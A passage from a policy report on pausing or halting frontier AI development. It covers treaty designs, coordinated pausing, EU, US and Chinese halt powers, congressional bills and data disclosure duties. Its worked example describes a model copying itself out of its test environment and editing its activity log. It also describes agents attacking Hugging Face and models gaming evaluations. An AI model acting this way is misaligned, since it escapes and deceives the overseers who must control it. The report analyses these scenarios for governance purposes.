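| Any one of seven | More than 99.9% | 30% |
| At least four of seven | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| All seven | 48% | Almost none |

A majority vote looks best by a wide margin, though it would do less well in practice because the institutes would probably use similar tests and make some of the same mistakes. Requiring unanimity would still be risky, because one institute under pressure from its own government could block every pause. Unanimity is safer for votes on *loosening* a rule, as with MIRI's exceptions, because a single doubtful member can keep the restriction in place.

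### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme is narrower than either treaty and began as a plan for companies. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, protects it from theft, investigates the capability and adds safeguards.
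5. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

A pause would cover training (including fine-tuning), deployment, and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They cannot restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download, so participating companies would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

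The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who can make a developer stop. In the first, each company decides for itself under public pressure. In the second, companies agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all contract with one auditor, which tests their models and tells the other companies when a model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

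In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 specialists thought that companies trying to build human-level AI should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows less agreement than it seems to, because the question left "sufficiently dangerous" undefined. Alaga and Schuett do not define the threshold either. They want it to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but low enough to avoid missing dangerous models. They also do not specify when two models count as "similar", and a rival with a lot to lose would have a strong reason to argue that its own model was different.

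### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, support for some kind of slowdown had spread within the industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The proposals that followed mostly address how rivals could slow down together.

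Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that governments should not try to negotiate how fast AI may advance. They should agree in advance on when to brake. Wagman, who previously led Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the two countries can do this without shared values or trust, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems. She suggests several early indicators:

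- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

When these indicators show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause. An authority could measure some of the indicators, but it would also have to judge whether the safeguards were keeping up, and American and Chinese experts could disagree about that for months. An agreement that named particular safeguards for each capability would leave less to argue about.

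Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further than Wagman's claim that restraint can be rational, and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. This is not obvious. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The answer changes if racing is dangerous enough to the winner. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 3, a lead won by racing alone at 4 and a catastrophe at −10. If *q* is the chance that racing alone ends in catastrophe, racing is worth

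4 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 4 − 14*q*

This is less than 3 when *q* is above about 7%. A government that puts the risk at 10% should therefore hold back if its rival does. If the rival raced, much of the danger would exist anyway, and a state that held back might only lose its lead. Restraint is therefore rational for both sides only if each is fairly confident that the other will hold back too. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right about development, a halt could cover it as well as public release.

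Amodei rejects a general stop. In June he said that the government should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but the plan he published in September mainly calls for slowing down. Its three steps need not happen in order. First, each frontier company gives outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

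Under Amodei's plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Its advantage over a blanket ban is that it would slow careless companies without stopping careful ones. But "enough time" is even vaguer than "unacceptable risk", and evaluators who can only report their findings cannot make a company wait.

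### Should the trigger be automatic?

An automatic trigger has the advantage of speed, since a halt could begin within hours. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks become about 40% longer during a two-month expert review, and eight times as long if a decision has to wait a year for an annual conference.

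A fixed threshold prevents anyone from taking account of circumstances. A rule that stopped every model that reached a certain score would stop a harmless model with an unusual ability and miss a dangerous one that scored just below it. Experts could correct both errors, but they might well reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Anthropic concedes, in an essay that Felstead discusses, that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

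Politicians are slower still and usually know less about the technology. But they have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for cures and economic growth, because that is not a technical question. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that the pace be set by a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would reduce the influence of industry and of national rivalry. However, an assembly could hardly meet every time a test produced a worrying result, so it seems better suited to setting the acceptable level of risk than to ordering individual halts.

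Developers could try to bend any of these arrangements towards their own interests. If the trigger were automatic, they would lobby mostly before the rule took effect, over the threshold and how to measure it. They could lobby an expert body on every case, and many of the people qualified to serve on one have worked for AI companies or may hope to. A government might also use its power against a company it disliked, or spare a domestic company it favoured.

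An agreement could combine the advantages by making a short first halt automatic and requiring a decision to extend it. A model that crossed the threshold might be halted for two weeks while experts examined it, and the oversight body would then have to vote for any longer halt. Halts caused by false alarms would last only days, and the experts would not have to decide while the model was still running. However, as with the 90-day limit in the invented clause, a divided body could let the halt lapse by failing to agree.

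### One warning sign under each design

Suppose an American company is halfway through training a very large model. In a test on 1 March, the model copies itself to a server outside its test environment in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 1 in 10 a month earlier. Twice, it then edits the activity log. Early copies of the model are already writing code for its successor. A Chinese company training a similar model is about three months behind.

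Under MIRI's draft, neither run would be legal. If the US government discovered the American run on 1 March, it would have to report and halt the run. China would have the same duty once it discovered its own company's run. The test result would matter only if the runs were below the limit. In that case, ISIA could pause the American run because of the copying, and the Chinese run too if ISIA defined the class of training runs broadly enough.

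Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the auditors would take the result to the safety institutes. The company would probably argue that the test environment was badly built and that the model could not do the same against real defences. Training could continue while the institutes considered this, unless they had the power to order a temporary stop. If they then paused development, they would need to specify whether the pause covered the copies of the model writing code.

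Alaga and Schuett's scheme would work faster if its members had already agreed that a model failed the evaluation by succeeding in half of the attempts. The American company would stop training, contain the model and notify other developers. Containment should also end the model's coding work. The Chinese company would have to stop if it had joined a binding version of the scheme and accepted that its model was similar. In the purely voluntary version, both companies could carry on.

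Wagman's agreement might have applied before March. For example, the two governments could have agreed that if a model copied itself even once in a test, they would pause further training of that model and of others at the same level. Both countries would then have paused training after the February result, when the model still failed nine times out of ten, but they would have done so even if its single success had been a fluke.

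Under Amodei's first step, an embedded evaluator could see the test result and report it. The company would be expected to find the cause and strengthen its safeguards before going much further, but it could keep training in the meantime. The Chinese company would have no obligation unless the third step had succeeded.

### Would a conditional halt come too late?

Supporters of a standing limit worry that the first clear warning may come too late. In the hypothetical case, self-copying rose from 10% to 60% within a month, so a threshold of 50% left no time to prepare. Wagman shares this concern, so she wants governments to act on early indicators rather than wait for the dangerous capability itself.

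Scher and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to a conditional treaty, because they think nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, the people who decide whether a model is safe under such a treaty are not yet able to make that decision. A standing limit would only postpone this serious problem, since somebody must eventually decide that larger models are safe enough to allow. But it would give researchers years to learn how to make that judgement while no one was training a larger model.

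The usual defence of a conditional halt is that governments are more likely to accept it. It requires little of them until something triggers it, so a government that doubts the danger can sign without expecting to give up much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their own agreement does not yet exist, and they propose reaching it in stages.

That defence was stronger when the Existential Risk Observatory first proposed its treaty in 2024. Since then, Anthropic has announced that it has met its own threshold for accelerating AI research, so the first of Wagman's indicators may already be present. Governments negotiating now would have to either accept a halt almost immediately or set the trigger above the current level and risk the next increase in speed leaving them too little time to act.

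### Does a standing limit give up too much?

Opponents of a standing limit object that it imposes its full burden even if the danger turns out to be small. A conditional halt that never takes effect requires almost nothing of companies beyond testing and paperwork, whereas MIRI's draft would make them give up every new frontier model from the first day.

Scher and colleagues agree that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. Their proposal would reduce what people lose under a ban by leaving today's models in use. They add that a halt could help with mass unemployment and military instability, so people who are not worried about rogue AI might still support it.

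Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is a strong argument against an American ban, but a much weaker one against a treaty that China had joined and each side could verify. His other concern, that people would go without the benefits of AI, applies even to a perfectly enforced treaty and becomes stronger the longer the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement, which tens of thousands of people signed in 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Those conditions might take decades to meet, so anyone who considers the danger remote will think a standing limit would deprive people of a great deal.

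### Can companies lawfully agree to pause?

Competition law is an obstacle to pacts between companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

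A safety argument might not help even if a court did weigh the benefits. When an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

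The risk differs between the four versions of coordinated pausing. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides alone, since there is no agreement, but a great deal if companies formally promise one another to pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and checks on compliance, are also good evidence of an agreement.

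On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present these remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so the companies could lose even if those concerns are sincere.

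AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, implying that the companies want protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse". This suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

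There may be less drastic options than a formal antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. One suggested that the Justice Department reply quickly when companies ask whether it would challenge a specific plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, believes that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. Congress could also protect narrower forms of cooperation, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. Just Security describes a bipartisan bill that would do so for work on AI security risks. Under such rules, companies could defend sharing a warning about a dangerous model much more easily than agreeing to stop building one.

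Felstead argues that companies obeying a binding statute are plainly not conspiring with one another, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. The same should be true of a treaty implemented through national law. Competition law is therefore a strong objection to a pause that companies arrange privately, and it gives those who want a halt a reason to seek one from legislators.

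## Powers to order a halt in national law

The European Union, the United States and China can each make a developer stop supplying a model. None has a law that requires a halt when a specified warning sign appears. Officials decide case by case, and their powers mostly cover the supply of a finished model, not its training.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

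The Commission would normally take several steps before seeking a halt. It can first ask for documents. If the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending a "qualified alert" about a model. Under Article 93, the Commission may then "request" that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

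Article 93 sets a looser test for a recall than for measures to reduce a risk. The Commission can demand risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A recall only has to meet the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer's lawyers would argue that the harsher measure needs at least as much evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a court might well agree.

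A developer has the right to be heard before the Commission acts, normally with at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can act first in an urgent case. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack were loose for 12 days, so the episode could have ended before a regulator that waited for a reply had acted. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

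These powers are designed for products. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a company would have difficulty withdrawing or recalling a model it has never supplied. The Commission might try to reach a model used only inside a company through its power to demand risk reduction, but it is unclear whether it could stop a training run that way.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model in its first four months with these powers. It is receiving relevant evidence, such as OpenAI's report about the German website that its agents took over.

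### How the US government took two models offline

The United States has no statute written to stop a dangerous model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release. A draft gave officials 90 days for the examination, but the signed order cut this to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

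Ten days later the government used a much older power, export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would now need an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models, which it had just released. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national as an export even within the country, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

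The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) draws on press reports that a US company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. It reportedly gave users access to hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant to restrict, such as finding unknown security flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

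The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds both uses new in several ways:

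- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that remote use of software on someone else's servers is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that authority now.
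- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person everywhere.

A company has few ways to challenge such a letter. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on the first ground. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

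The halt ended in two steps. On 26 June, a letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as recording Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards", without further detail. Lutnick then withdrew the controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both models were back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

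### What a halt without a defined trigger looks like

The June order's one clear advantage was speed. Two widely used models went offline almost at once, and nobody had needed to foresee this particular danger and write it into law. A statute with a fixed list of triggers might not have covered a method of bypassing a model's safeguards.

But without a trigger, the order was impossible to assess. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weaknesses, a rule based on those weaknesses would have halted its competitors too, but the public had no way to know if it was wrong. Just Security notes speculation that the administration had singled the company out, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. A published test would have given a court something to compare the decision with, though it would not have prevented a biased decision.

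Other developers could learn little from the case. The letter did not specify a score that a model must stay below or a safeguard that would have been enough, so a company that wanted to avoid the same treatment could only ask officials what they wanted. Something close to this happened on 26 June, when OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

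The order's scope also had little to do with the danger. An export control restricts who gets access, and the letter did not bar Americans from using the models. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate American users from everyone else. Anthropic could lawfully have kept training a successor with American staff, while its foreign employees, presumably including some who could have helped fix the problem, were shut out for two weeks. If the worry had been loss of control, a nationality test would have been almost useless.

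### State laws

The two best-known state laws on frontier AI do not authorize officials to order a halt. California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek fines for violations, but it does not let any official order a developer to stop training or withdraw a model.

New York came closer to a power to order a halt when its legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is about transparency and reporting.

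### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the federal government an explicit halting power. The most relevant bills differ in what would trigger a halt and in how much would stop:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Danger from a model; in the July version, imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | The dangerous model | July version in committee; revised version published |
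| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release, until the regulator approves it | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger before release; serious and immediate danger at any time | Commerce Secretary | Release of the model, or the model itself in an emergency | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None needed for the ban | Congress, by passing it | Superintelligence, listed precursors and advanced development | Introduced in September |

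The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeals procedure and would give developers far more protection than Anthropic had in June. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer that received an emergency order could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

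The same section would have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like an attempt to prevent a repeat of June's export controls, but it might not have done so, because officials could have used those controls again by citing the risk of diversion to foreign spies instead of catastrophe.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July version, has not formally joined the new one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills that would set up a regulator, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk. None of the three bills now overrides stronger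 state laws, so California or New York could still add its own halting power.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would reverse the burden of proof, much as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does. An advanced model could not go on sale without approval, so the regulator would not have to find a danger first. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. However, a licence to release a model would not cover what a company does with it before then, which is when the 2026 incidents began.

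The SAFE AI Act draft addresses this gap most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, require companies to observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the three that would let an authority act on research speed, the warning sign that METR measured at Anthropic.

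The draft bill outlined in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes an emergency power for models that pose what Representative Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown about 23-fold by then, and rules written for today's models might no longer make much sense.

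The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would set a standing limit. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Someone would still have to decide whether a given model had those traits, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the list would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

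### How the bills would have applied in July

The attack on Hugging Face roughly shows how these powers would work. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk to justify an emergency order, which would have been difficult because the attack injured nobody. Approval under the MONITOR Act would not have mattered, because OpenAI was running an internal test. The SAFE draft would have placed evaluators on site beforehand, and its standard of "serious and immediate danger" seems easier to meet than imminent catastrophic risk, though lawyers could dispute whether data theft qualifies.

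No emergency power would have helped before 20 July, when OpenAI itself traced the attack to its agents. An order also works only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The ability to throttle might have been useful in June, when Anthropic had no quick way to stop only part of its service.

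### How high to set the test

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

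A company spokesperson called these "sensible policies". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This argument has some merit, because the June order shows how much officials can do under vague powers, and a precise test would remove some of that freedom.

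The phrase "foreseeable, imminent risk" also leaves open how probable the harm must be. In the earlier worked example, a halt was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 2%. A judge would probably not consider a 2% chance of disaster at some point next year "imminent". Such a test suits a model that somebody is about to use for an attack, but it suits loss of control less well, because the danger may never be both imminent and still avoidable.

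### Prospects for the bills

None of the bills has passed either chamber. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and also to the Science Committee, the day it was introduced in July. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same week, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of three other Senate AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

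The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who lead most of these proposals, will control the next Congress, but the president can veto what they pass. Of the three proposals that would set up a regulator, only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor.

### What Chinese law allows

China's main rules on chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. If a provider breaks them and refuses to correct the violation, or if the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms, which gives officials a chance to delay a launch.

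Regulators can order a halt when a provider breaches rules that are largely about content, personal data and security. The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover the training and internal use that matter most for loss of control. A provider can seek administrative review of the order or sue, as with other official penalties.

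In practice, Chinese regulators can act faster and more widely than this text suggests. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York. A Chinese AI company would be unlikely to fight a similar order. A treaty partner would find it harder to tell whether the government had chosen to issue such an order than whether the company would obey it.

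ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* reports that on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. "Whole life cycle" could include training, which the 2023 measures leave out. The government has yet to produce the text that would determine whether officials could halt a training run, and on what evidence.

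### The White House Accord

The US administration's own answer to the summer's incidents was an agreement without legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

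1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company corrects the problems.

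Unlike the EU's recall power and the Chinese measures, the accord covers training as well as release. If OpenAI had worked this way in the spring, the second layer might have questioned the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. But the accord doesn't oblige a company to stop anything, however bad the findings are, whereas the Seoul promise of 2024 did include a commitment to halt.

The accord carries no penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The administration has since increased the pressure slightly.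 Its AI task force, known as the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### The case against binding rules

The administration's main argument is about China. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, which the administration expected to win with a hands-off policy. If a halt binds only American companies, they lose time while Chinese companies keep working. This objection weakened the case for a national halt in the earlier calculation.

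A second argument concerns cost. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups, and called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). This is a good reason to prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules, but a weak reason to have no rule at all. Start-ups also have little to fear from the frontier bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with revenue above $50 million.

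Some critics who are open to regulation doubt that anyone can write the rules yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that one proposed federal framework depends on evaluating loss of control and recursive self-improvement, for which there are no agreed methods. The framework leaves CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, for which officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. An undefined term in a reporting law causes confusion and paperwork, but in a law that halts a company's main product, it would cause something more like the June order.

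In September, more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They argue that AI companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary access extends only as far as a company allows. The record of voluntary halts supports this argument, since companies set the terms of each one.

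The administration's conduct in June is also hard to reconcile with its arguments. It made a leading American company withdraw its two best models in the middle of the race it describes, with less notice and explanation than any of the pending bills would allow. Officials might reply that such a power should work this way, because it places no burden on developers until someone uses it, and Lutnick gave it up after 19 days. A statute would be slower to change if its trigger turned out to be wrong. But companies now face a possible halt even without a statute, and they can't find out in advance what would trigger one.

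## The duty to hand over data

When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two models offline in June, it reportedly acted on a warning from another company. An oversight body that depended on tips would miss most warning signs, because nearly all the evidence is on the developer's servers. A disclosure duty makes the developer give the body specified data by a set time. The data must be enough for outsiders to judge whether a warning sign is real, and must arrive while a halt could still help.

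### What an oversight body would need to see

| Data | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The size of the run, what the training rewarded, when a behaviour first appeared | How the finished model will act in a new situation |
| Evaluation results | What the model managed to do in a test | That it can do no more than that |
| Activity logs | What an agent did, when, and to whose systems | Why it did so, or anything the developer failed to record |
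| Internal risk assessments | What the company believed, and when | Whether the company was right |
| Access to the model | Whether outsiders get the same results | How the model acts when it does not suspect a test |

Logs are the strongest evidence that an incident happened, but on their own they do little to explain it. An inspector with only the logs of the Hugging Face attack would know that the agents broke in. The more worrying finding came from the training records, which showed that one training run had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their tasks.

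Evaluation results mean little without the details behind them. If a company runs twenty tests and sends the regulator only the three most reassuring results, the regulator can get a false picture even if every figure is accurate. The duty therefore has to cover failed and abandoned tests, the number of attempts and the tools the model had.

Internal risk assessments are useful mainly for comparison with what a company tells the public. Anthropic's private report on research speed in August was less certain than its public one, and a regulator would want to know that. But employees who expect a regulator to read their assessments may write them more guardedly, or settle the difficult points by phone instead of in writing.

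Access to the model lets inspectors check the developer's results instead of trusting them. This access can be limited to sending the model questions, as a customer would, or extend to running it without safeguards, retraining a copy, or holding the weights. Most checks do not require a copy of the weights.

To determine whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is one of the triggers, the body would also need figures on computing power, staffing and algorithmic progress, like those METR used at Anthropic.

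### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Existing laws ask for far less than the table lists. They mostly require a short report after an incident:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
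| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether internal use was involved | Similar to California's | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response and cause |
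| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Modelled on California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

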